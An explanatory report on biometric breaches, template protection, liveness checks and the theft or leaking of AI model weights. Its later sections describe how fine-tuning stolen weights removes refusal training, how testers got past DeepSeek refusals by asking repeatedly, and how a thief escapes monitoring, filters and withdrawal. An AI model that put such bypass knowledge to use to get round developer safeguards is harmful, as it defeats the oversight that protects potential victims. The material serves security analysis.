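The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, disclosed the scale of its data breaches in stages. eWeek's *OPM Says Far More Fingerprint Data Stolen Than First Reported* (2015) reports that the agency first said about 4 million current and former employees were affected. In July 2015 it disclosed a second breach, which affected 21.5 million people and included the theft of 1.1 million fingerprint records. On 23 September it raised the number of stolen fingerprint records to about 5.6 million. The thieves also took security-clearance paperwork containing answers to very personal questions.

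In August 2019, researchers working with the review site vpnMentor reported an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, a building access system from the South Korean company Suprema. They said the database contained the fingerprints of more than a million people, as well as face data and unencrypted passwords. They also said they could edit the records, so an intruder could have added their own fingerprint to an employee's account and walked in. An employer could reverse that by deleting the added fingerprint, but could do nothing about any copies an intruder had made of employees' fingerprints.

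An intruder stole fingerprints and palm prints, along with medical and financial records, from NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder copied files between about 25 November 2025 and 11 February 2026, apparently after a breach at an outside supplier. The hospital system noticed on 2 February and says it secured its network immediately, but by its own dates the intruder had access for another nine days. It reported 1.8 million affected people to the federal health department, according to The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people*. The stolen data varied from person to person, so not all of them lost fingerprints, and the notice gives no separate count of those who did. In July the extortion group LeakNet claimed to have data on more than 12 million people, but SC Media's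 *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) found no confirmation from the hospitals or regulators.

ClarityCheck, a service for looking up strangers by photograph or phone number, mistakenly left 9,042,977 image files on an open server, where the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found them in folders with names such as "faces" and "profiles". TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* says the images showed adults, teenagers and children. Users had apparently uploaded them to find out who was pictured, so many of those people may never have heard of ClarityCheck. A separate mistake exposed email addresses and phone numbers, according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026). The company closed the server quickly after Fowler contacted it. Nobody seems to have offered the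 collection for sale, but it is unclear how long the server was open or whether anyone else found it.

The largest case involves IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. On 31 August 2026, a source told the journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a new dark-web service offering scans of about 170 million identity documents from the United States and Canada. Krebs on Security's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) lists more than 153 million driver's licences, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards.

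Krebs tested the claim by running a blank search, which returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million results. He found his own licence, photographed front and back in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. With permission from more than a dozen friends and relatives, he searched for their licences and found nine. All nine confirmed that they had been travelling on or near the date of their scan. Several had rented cars from Hertz. Another researcher had shown his licence at a cannabis shop that used IDScan, which was an important clue to the source.

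IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that the page had an instruction for search engines not to list it. The company's own estimate is much smaller than the sellers' figure of 153 million scans. It gave a preliminary total of 13 to 15 million people in a filing to Illinois on 17 September, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, also gives a figure of 13 million.

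Both numbers could be right if the database contains ten to twelve licence scans per person. That is believable for a regular customer of a cannabis shop but seems high for someone who rents a car once a year. IDScan didn't explain its estimate, and it said it had not seen the complete set because the sellers wanted payment. The company puts the intrusion between April and September 2026, but the sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year.

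Nexus disappeared after Krebs published his report, but its operators presumably still have the files, and any customers still have what they bought. One of the licences on sale belonged to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. In November six members of Congress wrote to several identity-checking companies, warning that the scans included those of senior military and intelligence officials. They said the breach would be hard to remedy "even where no further crime is committed" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). Smalley also reports that Krebs has found more than two dozen such companies that store scanned documents, often by default, and that their business customers often have to pay extra to stop it.

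### How much harm has followed?

After the 2015 breach, OPM said federal experts believed that the ability to misuse fingerprint data was limited but could change as technology evolved. The Scientific American commentary went further and called the theft more symbolic than practical, because a criminal would have to break the encryption, turn the template back into a fingerprint, make a physical copy and then find a reader with no other safeguards. The same breach also exposed addresses and birth dates, which were much easier to exploit.

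Part of that argument rests on a guess. Kayvan Alikhani of RSA, which made the SecurID tokens, took OPM's reassuring statement to mean that the fingerprints were probably encrypted templates. Schneier says the agency stored copies of actual fingerprints. If Schneier is right, a thief could go straight to making the fake finger.

Schneier was mainly concerned with how long the fingerprints would remain useful. He wrote that if cash machines accepted fingerprints in twenty years' time, the stolen database would become very profitable to criminals. This is compatible with the commentary, which was about what a criminal could do in 2015. In the earlier model of harm, a fingerprint's daily misuse value may be close to zero for years and then rise, while its shelf life is about as long as its owner's life.

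The evidence of misuse is stronger for faces and documents than for fingerprints. Sellers have offered faces and licence scans for sale, and fraudsters have used some of the faces. But fraud reports are unlikely to show whether the fingerprints stolen from OPM have been misused. Schneier suspected that China was behind the theft, and an intelligence service that recognised an American officer from a fingerprint would have good reason to keep it secret.

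The help victims receive is designed for a different kind of loss. NYC Health + Hospitals offered 24 months of identity protection, including credit monitoring, to anyone who had been a patient or worker there since 2020. A 30-year-old nurse might have the same fingerprints for another fifty years, so the protection would cover about 4% of that time. Even during those two years, credit monitoring would not detect someone using a copy of the nurse's fingerprint to open a door. The notice advises people to change exposed passwords and consider freezing their credit, but gives no advice about fingerprints or palm prints.

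## Can body traits still be used for authentication after they leak?

A nurse whose fingerprints leaked cannot change them, but the hospital can change how it stores fingerprints and what else it requires for entry. How much those changes help depends mainly on whether the thief has a template or a picture of the fingerprints.

A face recognition system can revoke a stolen template and make a new one from the same face, according to *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (Bhatta, King and Bowyer, 2025). The paper therefore calls it a misunderstanding that a person with compromised biometrics "has no recourse", as Illinois legislators wrote in the state's biometric privacy law. Its argument is good for templates but much weaker for photographs.

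### Cancelable biometrics

Engineers can make a template replaceable by scrambling it with a key and storing only the scrambled version, a method called *cancelable biometrics*. If the stored version leaks, the operator scrambles the same trait again with a new key.

In the earlier face-matching example, the customer's template was (0.6, 0.8, 0) at enrolment and (0.8, 0.6, 0) the next day, and the system accepted any score above 0.7. Suppose that with key A, the system swaps the first and third numbers and reverses the sign of the second, and that with key B, it moves the first number to the end.

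| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at enrolment | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Next day's reading | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Score | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The customer scores 0.96 with either key, the same as with no key. Suppose a thief steals the template made with key A, and the operator switches to key B. If the thief submits the stolen template, it scores 0 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the system rejects it. With hundreds of numbers and a random key, the stolen template would usually score close to 0.

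The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 covers the protection of biometric data. Bhatta and colleagues list its four requirements for cancelable templates:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly work back from the stored template to the original trait.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can easily tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Revocability:** the operator can cancel a leaked template and make a new one.
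- **Preserved accuracy:** the system recognises people about as well as it would without the protection.

The example meets the revocability and accuracy requirements, but it is irreversible and unlinkable only while the key stays secret. A thief who also has key A can undo the swap and the sign change to get (0.6, 0.8, 0), then rebuild a face from it by template inversion. The scheme therefore adds very little protection if the operator keeps the keys on the same server as the templates.

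*Cancelable Biometric Template Generation Using Random Feature Vector Transformations* (Ragendhu, Thomas and Emmanuel, 2025) describes another approach, which discards information so that no key can restore it. For example, a system might replace each number in a group of three with the group's median. Both (2, 9, 4) and (1, 4, 30) become (4, 4, 4), so a thief can't tell which was the original. The system can't tell either, so it may confuse people whose original templates were different.

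Their own method makes 15 to 30 versions of a template, each with different random groups, and stores only the distances between the versions. They report a worst-case *equal error rate* of 1.5% for faces and 1.7% for fingerprints. This is the error rate when the system is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right person, so at 1.5% it accepts about one stranger in 67.

A stricter setting can make a voice authentication scheme turn away many genuine customers. *ChaRVoC* (Vo-Hoang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) combines a code computed from the speaker's voice with a secret number the speaker memorises, so a new number produces a new template. With the false match rate set at one in a thousand, the system recognised the right speaker 75% of the time on one set of recordings and 48% on a noisy set. Much of that shortfall may come from the difficulty of recognising voices rather than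 from the template protection.

### Fuzzy extractors

A *fuzzy extractor* turns a trait into a cryptographic key. Ordinary cryptography fails if even one bit of a key is wrong, but two scans of the same finger never agree exactly. The extractor therefore stores *helper data* that lets it correct small differences between scans. The operator doesn't have to keep this data secret.

Suppose a phone chooses the random key 101. It writes each digit three times, which gives 111 000 111. The owner's finger produces the reading 101 100 011. The phone compares the two strings and writes 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ:

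| | |
|---|---|
| Key with each digit tripled | 111 000 111 |
| Fingerprint reading | 101 100 011 |
| Helper data | 010 100 100 |

The phone keeps the helper data and deletes the key and the reading. The next day the sensor gets the third digit wrong and reads 100 100 011. The phone flips each digit of the reading where the helper data has a 1, which gives 110 000 111. It then takes a majority vote in each group of three and recovers the key, 101. If a stranger's finger reads 010 101 110, the same flips give 000 001 010, and the vote produces 000, which is the wrong key.

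To replace the key, the phone picks a new one and computes new helper data. But in this simple version, a thief with the old key and old helper data can combine them to get the original reading, then use it to recover the new key. *BlowLive* (Chekole, Halim and colleagues, 2026) credits Dodis and colleagues with introducing fuzzy extractors, and Boyen with later developing versions that stay secure when someone enrols the same trait several times.

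A more basic limit is how unpredictable the trait is. Cryptographers measure this as *entropy*, in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. If everyone's fingers produced one of only four readings, a thief would need at most four guesses. A key made from such a reading would have two bits of strength, even if it were 128 digits long.

The false match rate roughly limits how strong a key derived from a real trait can be. Suppose a fuzzy extractor for faces gives the right key to one stranger in 10,000. A thief who copies the helper data can run 10,000 strangers' photographs through the extractor at home, where no verifier counts the failed attempts, and has a 63% chance that at least one produces the key. Breaches such as IDScan's have already given thieves millions of faces to try. The thief also needs a way to recognise the right key, such as an encrypted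 file that it opens. Such a key has about 13 bits of strength. Even at one in a million it would have only about 20, while ordinary encryption keys have at least 128.

Chekole and colleagues try to compensate for a fixed trait by adding one that people can change. Their system derives a key from the user's face and the sound of the user blowing on a phone. After a leak, the user can enrol a different way of blowing. The researchers report 99.56% accuracy for the blowing sound alone, but they tested only 50 people, so it is hard to know how often strangers would match in a large population.

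### Face matchers that make their own replacement templates

Bhatta and colleagues argue that face recognition systems can have revocable templates without a special transformation. They trained ten copies of the same neural network separately, using the same photographs and settings. Each copy recognised faces about equally well, but the other copies could not use its templates. An operator could therefore revoke a customer's stolen template by moving that customer to another copy, without re-enrolling anyone else.

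They tried this with two sizes of ResNet, a common network for analysing images, and with a newer design called a vision transformer. Across five standard tests, the ten copies of the larger ResNet averaged 97.49% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The smaller one averaged 96.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The transformer averaged 96.95%, but its copies varied more.

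To test revocation, the researchers took pairs of photographs of the same person, made a template from each photograph with a different copy of the model, and compared the two templates. In all 45 pairings of the ten copies, even the highest score was below the threshold for a false match rate of one in 10,000. The photographs were of Black and white women, groups for which face recognition tends to be less accurate. Training a copy took 10 to 18 hours on four graphics processors, which a large company could easily afford.

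Bowyer sits on an advisory board at FaceTec, a face verification company, though the researchers say the results don't necessarily apply to its products.

The evidence for irreversibility is weak. Bhatta and colleagues say that rebuilding a face from a template requires precise knowledge of the network and its training, but several of the inversion attacks covered earlier worked without it. The 45 pairings show that an old template fails when a thief submits it directly, but not what happens if the thief first turns it into a face and submits that face to the new copy of the network.

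A thief with a photograph doesn't need to do any of this. In the three-number example, the system applies key B to whatever face it receives. If the thief's photograph produces (0.8, 0.6, 0), the system scrambles it and gives it the customer's score of 0.96. A new key doesn't stop the thief, because the system supplies the key. Bhatta and colleagues accept this limit. They assume face images are already public and rely on presentation attack detection to stop people from using them.

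The operator could instead give the key to the customer, perhaps on a card or phone. The photograph alone would then fail, but most of the security would come from the card or phone, which the operator can replace.

### Passkeys: matching on the owner's device

*Passkeys* use a device in this way. They are login keys built on the FIDO2 standards, and the face or fingerprint only unlocks the key:

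1. When a customer registers, their phone creates two linked keys for that website. The phone keeps the private key, and the site stores the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.
2. At each login, the site sends the phone a random number.
3. The phone compares the customer's face or finger with a template that it stores itself. If they match, it signs the number with the private key.
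4. The site checks the signature and lets the customer in.

The site never receives the face, so a breach of the site exposes only public keys. A remote attacker who has the customer's photograph still needs the phone. If someone steals the phone, the site can delete the old public key and register a new one while the customer's face stays the same. The keys work only with the site's real web address, so a fake login page can't collect a signature that works on the real site.

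Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the final US government rules for logging in. They write that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", because anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and that few template protection schemes are available. Federal agencies may only use biometrics together with a physical device and must always offer an alternative. They should compare the trait on the user's own device, because a central system makes larger attacks possible. Private companies can follow the rules voluntarily.

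A stolen phone remains a risk if the thief can also fool its sensor. Some services copy passkeys between a customer's devices through an online account, so a thief who takes over that account may get the passkeys too. For their highest level of assurance, Temoshok and colleagues require a key that users can't export from the device.

Account recovery can also make an account's security depend more on a face again. ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test* reports that Google has introduced a selfie video as a backup for some personal accounts. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, enrolled an artificial face in two attempts. Two attempts are too few to give a success rate, but a passkey won't help much if a thief can get into the account by sending the recovery page a video of the customer's face.

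### What error rates do the US rules allow?

Passkeys can't show who someone is when they first open an account, so businesses still compare faces with identity documents at that point. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover this in a companion volume on identity proofing. The two volumes, SP 800-63B-4 and SP 800-63A-4, set different limits:

| | Logging in (63B) | Proving identity (63A) |
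|---|---|---|
| Wrong person matches | At most 1 in 10,000, for every demographic group | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Right person fails to match | Should be under 5% | At most 1% |
| Differences between groups | No separate margin | Error rates at most 25% worse than for everyone together |
| Fake traits accepted | Should be under 7% | Under 7% for remote checks |
| Presentation attack detection | Required for faces, recommended for fingerprints and irises | Required for remote checks |
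| Injection attacks | Should check that the sensor is genuine | Must look for virtual cameras and forged media |

The login rules also ban voice matching altogether.

The limit of one in 10,000 is for strangers who present their own faces. Temoshok and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for someone impersonating the customer. The 7% limit is more relevant to stolen traits, and it is quite generous. A login system with a good liveness check may allow ten failed attempts in a row before imposing delays. If each attempt with a fake had an independent 7% chance of success, a thief would have about a 52% chance of getting in within ten attempts. In practice, a mask that fails once will probably fail again, so the real figure should be lower. An agency can also set a lower limit on attempts, and the thief still needs the customer's device.

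Someone who opens an account with a stolen licence scan doesn't need the victim's device. NIST therefore requires the service to check that the document is physically present rather than a digital copy. After a successful check, the service must also send a notice to the applicant, usually at a confirmed postal address or phone number, explaining what to do if the recipient didn't apply. If the notice reaches the victim rather than the thief, the victim may learn of the fraud even if a deepfake has fooled every automated check.

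### How well do liveness checks work?

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems against presentation attacks. Twelve were passive, meaning they judged the image without asking the user to do anything, and six were active. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems but only one of the 12 passive ones met the department's limit for accepted attacks. That passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users.

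The test didn't cover injected video, so it provides little evidence about live deepfakes. A prerecorded fake can't respond to an unexpected instruction such as "turn your head", but live face-swapping software copies the movements of the person using it. Following the instruction is therefore weak evidence that the face is real. The instruction may still help because unusual movements can make the software produce visible errors.

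Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested this idea at Brno University of Technology in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). Six volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, with the attacks using two publicly available face-swapping programs. Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by several random gestures. The researchers used an existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program.

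The detector separated real faces from fakes with an AUC of 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 across the gestures. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The complete system accepted 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

Those percentages amount to two accepted attacks and four rejected genuine sessions. With so few attacks tested, the actual rate of accepted attacks could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%, and six volunteers don't represent a bank's customers. The rejection rate is also too high for most businesses, though a company could ask rejected customers to try again or visit a branch.

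Against one of the face-swapping programs, covering part of the face made detection worse than holding still, with an AUC of 0.840 instead of 0.910. The program had a feature that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the result, but the researchers didn't test it with the feature switched off. NIST requires staff who check identities by video call to ask for random actions, and one of its examples, moving an object between the camera and the face, may be a poor choice against this kind of software. The time taken to complete a gesture was a more useful signal, because the attacks generally took longer, especially when the gesture involved covering the face.

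Detectors that only inspect the picture seem less dependable on fakes from outside the laboratory. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested them on real political deepfakes from social media. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Commercial detectors generally did better but also struggled. A bank's liveness check might do better, because social media compresses videos heavily and many of the fakes showed more than a face. *DF26* (2026) found that most detectors that did well on an older collection of fakes did worse on videos from seven recent generators.

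A verifier can also examine where the video comes from. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, explain how a web page can request a change in a camera's resolution or frame rate. A physical camera often takes a moment to adjust its hardware, whereas a *virtual camera*, a program that imitates one, may respond almost immediately or report a change that it hasn't made. Cameras and browsers vary so much that no single clue is enough, and attackers can write programs that behave more like real cameras. For a stronger check, the device can sign a statement about its camera and software with a built-in key, but this depends on the device being secure.

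NIST doesn't set a maximum share of injected videos that a system may accept, and independent testing is fairly new. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (Biometric Update) describes CEN's European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), as the only formal one in use. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in 2026, and *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (Biometric Update, 2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for an international standard.

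Until these tests become common, a business that already knows its customers has good reason to ask for something besides a face. The hospital can likewise require both a badge and a fingerprint at its doors. A thief who copies the nurse's fingerprint then can't get in without the badge, and the hospital can cancel a lost badge in minutes.

### Harm that no login system can prevent

A better login doesn't stop someone from using a leaked face to identify a person. Cancelable templates could limit this harm in a future breach. If a company stored only unlinkable templates and kept the keys elsewhere, a thief who took the templates couldn't easily match them against another database. The company loses that benefit if it also keeps the original licence scans, but scans it deletes after the identity check can't be stolen from it in a later breach. NIST requires identity-checking services to publish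 a default retention period and a deletion process for biometric data, and recommends deleting a person's data on request.

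## What is lost when a model's weights leak?

A company can delete licence scans it no longer needs, but an AI developer has to keep its model's weights on working servers for as long as it sells access to the model. If somebody copies the weights, the developer can keep selling access to the model, but it loses all control over what other people do with the copy.

### What the file contains

A language model produces text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. If a small part of the network receives the inputs 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −1, it passes on 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. After training, the developer saves the weights in ordinary files, which anyone with access can copy.

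The weights of even a very large model can fit on one large hard drive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At two bytes per weight, that comes to 5.6 terabytes. Engineers often round the weights to save space, usually with some loss of quality, and at half a byte each the model would take up 1.4 terabytes.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model processes, so a thief could generate a million words for less than $7. These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs explains why the weights are worth stealing. The thief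 also needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND says a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

### What the thief can do and the developer can't

Besides running the model unobserved, someone who has the weights can *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model about their products, but it can also remove a model's refusals. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals. This learned behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can overwrite it.

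Anyone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sometimes a model will do harmful tasks even with that training in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download), occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

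Refusals are only one of a developer's safeguards. The others work because every request passes through the developer's servers, so a thief with the weights avoids them all at once:

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | On the thief's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Staff and software look for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off a customer who breaks the rules | The thief doesn't need an account |
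| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The thief can leave these programs out |
| Repairs | The developer retrains the model and moves every customer to the new version | The thief keeps the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The thief's copy still runs |

AISI makes this argument about weights that a developer publishes, but it applies equally to stolen ones. A thief may keep the copy private, which limits how many people can misuse it. But the developer may then not know who has the model, or even that a second copy exists.

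### The Mythos incident

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security first. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and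 a live demonstration. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

Neither account suggests that anyone copied the weights, although that headline calls the incident a leak. The group seems to have had the same kind of access as a thief with a stolen API key. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one contractor's systems. Anthropic could end the group's access by revoking a login or moving the model, although the group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg published its story. Neither step would have affected a copy of the weights.

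Even after a developer cuts off access to a model, users keep the answers they already received. If one of those answers was a working method for breaking into a program, it would remain useful until the program's maker fixed the flaw.

Users can also collect enough of a model's answers to train their own, which is called *distillation*. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling models including Claude, GPT and Gemini on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copy may be worse than the original, but its weights belong to the firm that trained it, so the original developer can't switch it off.

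David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so somebody was likely to share it.

### Three models that did leak

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted writing, added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories, and its source code and image-model weights soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the model at home and merged it with other models.

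The simplest way to blend a stolen model with another of the same design is to average their weights. A weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the blend. The blended file doesn't match the stolen one, so a website that searches for exact copies won't find it.

GitHub (2022) logged a takedown notice under NovelAI's name on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the break-in. Such a notice can remove copies from GitHub but not from people's own computers. NovelAI lost exclusive use of its model, though its service was still running in 2025. There seems to be no public estimate of what the loss cost.

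The next leak involved LLaMA, a much more important family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and about a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and had planned to publish them anyway.

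Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded LLaMA's weights, but people were already sharing them directly between computers. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, and named the result Alpaca. Other developers wrote software that could run LLaMA on a laptop. Researchers could also get the weights from Meta, so it is hard to know how much of this work depended on the leak.

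According to Nevo, people learned from the leak how little protection refusals offer once the weights are public. But nobody seems to have publicly traced a serious attack to the leaked files, which would be difficult because a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it. The files lost much of their appeal within five months, once their successor, Llama 2, was openly released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates that release to July 2023.

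In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The French company Mistral confirmed that the model was one of its own. It was similar to Mistral Medium, which the company sold access to, and better than the models Mistral had published. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer and said the company had distributed the model quite openly to its clients. He jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding the model's removal. Mistral may have lost some sales, but there is no documented harm to anyone else.

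RAND cites LLaMA and Miqu as evidence that one, or arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. Nevo doesn't consider either leak the kind of theft he worries about, because neither company had tried very hard to keep the weights secret. The three leaks are good evidence that nobody can recall published weights, but poor evidence of how much damage a dangerous model would do, because none of the owners thought their leaked model was dangerous.

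### Has anyone stolen a leading lab's best model?

No theft of a leading lab's frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. The incomplete models that intruders took from Fireworks AI belonged to its customers. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code was for Claude Code, its programming tool, and didn't include the weights of the model the tool uses. The "theft" in that title refers to an accusation that Chinese firms extracted Claude's abilities through large networks of accounts.

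The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the firms involved don't have the weights, since a firm that did would have less reason to query the model through so many accounts. Although no theft has been confirmed, one could have happened, because a government that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it and the developer might not notice. Nevo describes how Russian intelligence is thought to have tampered with updates from the software maker SolarWinds and then spent about 14 months undetected inside US government departments and large companies.

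### How far behind are the free models?

Someone who stole a leading lab's best model would have an advantage only while it was better than the capable models anyone can already download for free. People who think a leak would add little harm point out how short that period has become.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

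Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability.

AISI also tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

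| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate how long a stolen model would stay ahead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who took an unreleased model would start with a longer lead. Developers can also train models for well-known tests, which may make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is.

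### What a few months are worth

The earlier model of harm adds up an asset's daily misuse value over its shelf life. To measure the harm a theft adds, it makes sense to count only the days before an equally capable open-weight model appears, because after that the thief could have downloaded a similar model instead of stealing one.

Suppose misuse of a stolen model costs its victims $100,000 a day more than misuse of the best free model would. The table treats the lag as the time between the closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model. It compares a lag of 93 days with one of 200 days, roughly Barry's estimate for hacking.

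| When the thief copies the weights | Added harm, 93-day lag | Added harm, 200-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before release | $15.3 million | $26 million |
| On the day of release | $9.3 million | $20 million |
| 60 days after release | $3.3 million | $14 million |

If the thief needs a month to get the model running after its release, each of the last two rows falls by $3 million. With the short lag, that delay leaves a thief who copies the weights 60 days after release with only three useful days. Many criminals may not think that is worth the trouble, especially since the free models can be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated attacks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

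But the $100,000 figure is arbitrary, and the answer depends on it as much as on the lag. If the stolen model instead creates a one in 10,000 chance each day of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a day, or $93 million with the short lag and $200 million with the long one. The chance of at least one attack is about 1% with the short lag and 2% with the long one. Halving the lag halves the risk, but even the smaller risk may be unacceptable if the attack is bad enough.

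### Do dangerous abilities expire?

Nevo accepts that a stolen model loses value in a race between countries as better models come out, although in 2024 he thought a theft might give the thief years of advantage. That estimate looks too long now that anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best. His main concern is misuse, and he argues that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it still can after its developer releases a better one.

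There is good evidence that older abilities remain dangerous. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a stolen closed model of that age could presumably have done the same.

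But GLM-5.3 is free to download. Nevo is right that the stolen model would still be dangerous. Once an equally capable model is free, though, preventing the theft would no longer keep that ability from an attacker. So the disagreement depends largely on whether such a model will appear.

Open-weight models have usually caught up with closed models in general ability within months. SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined score from four tests by December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Raschka found that several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind closed models at release.

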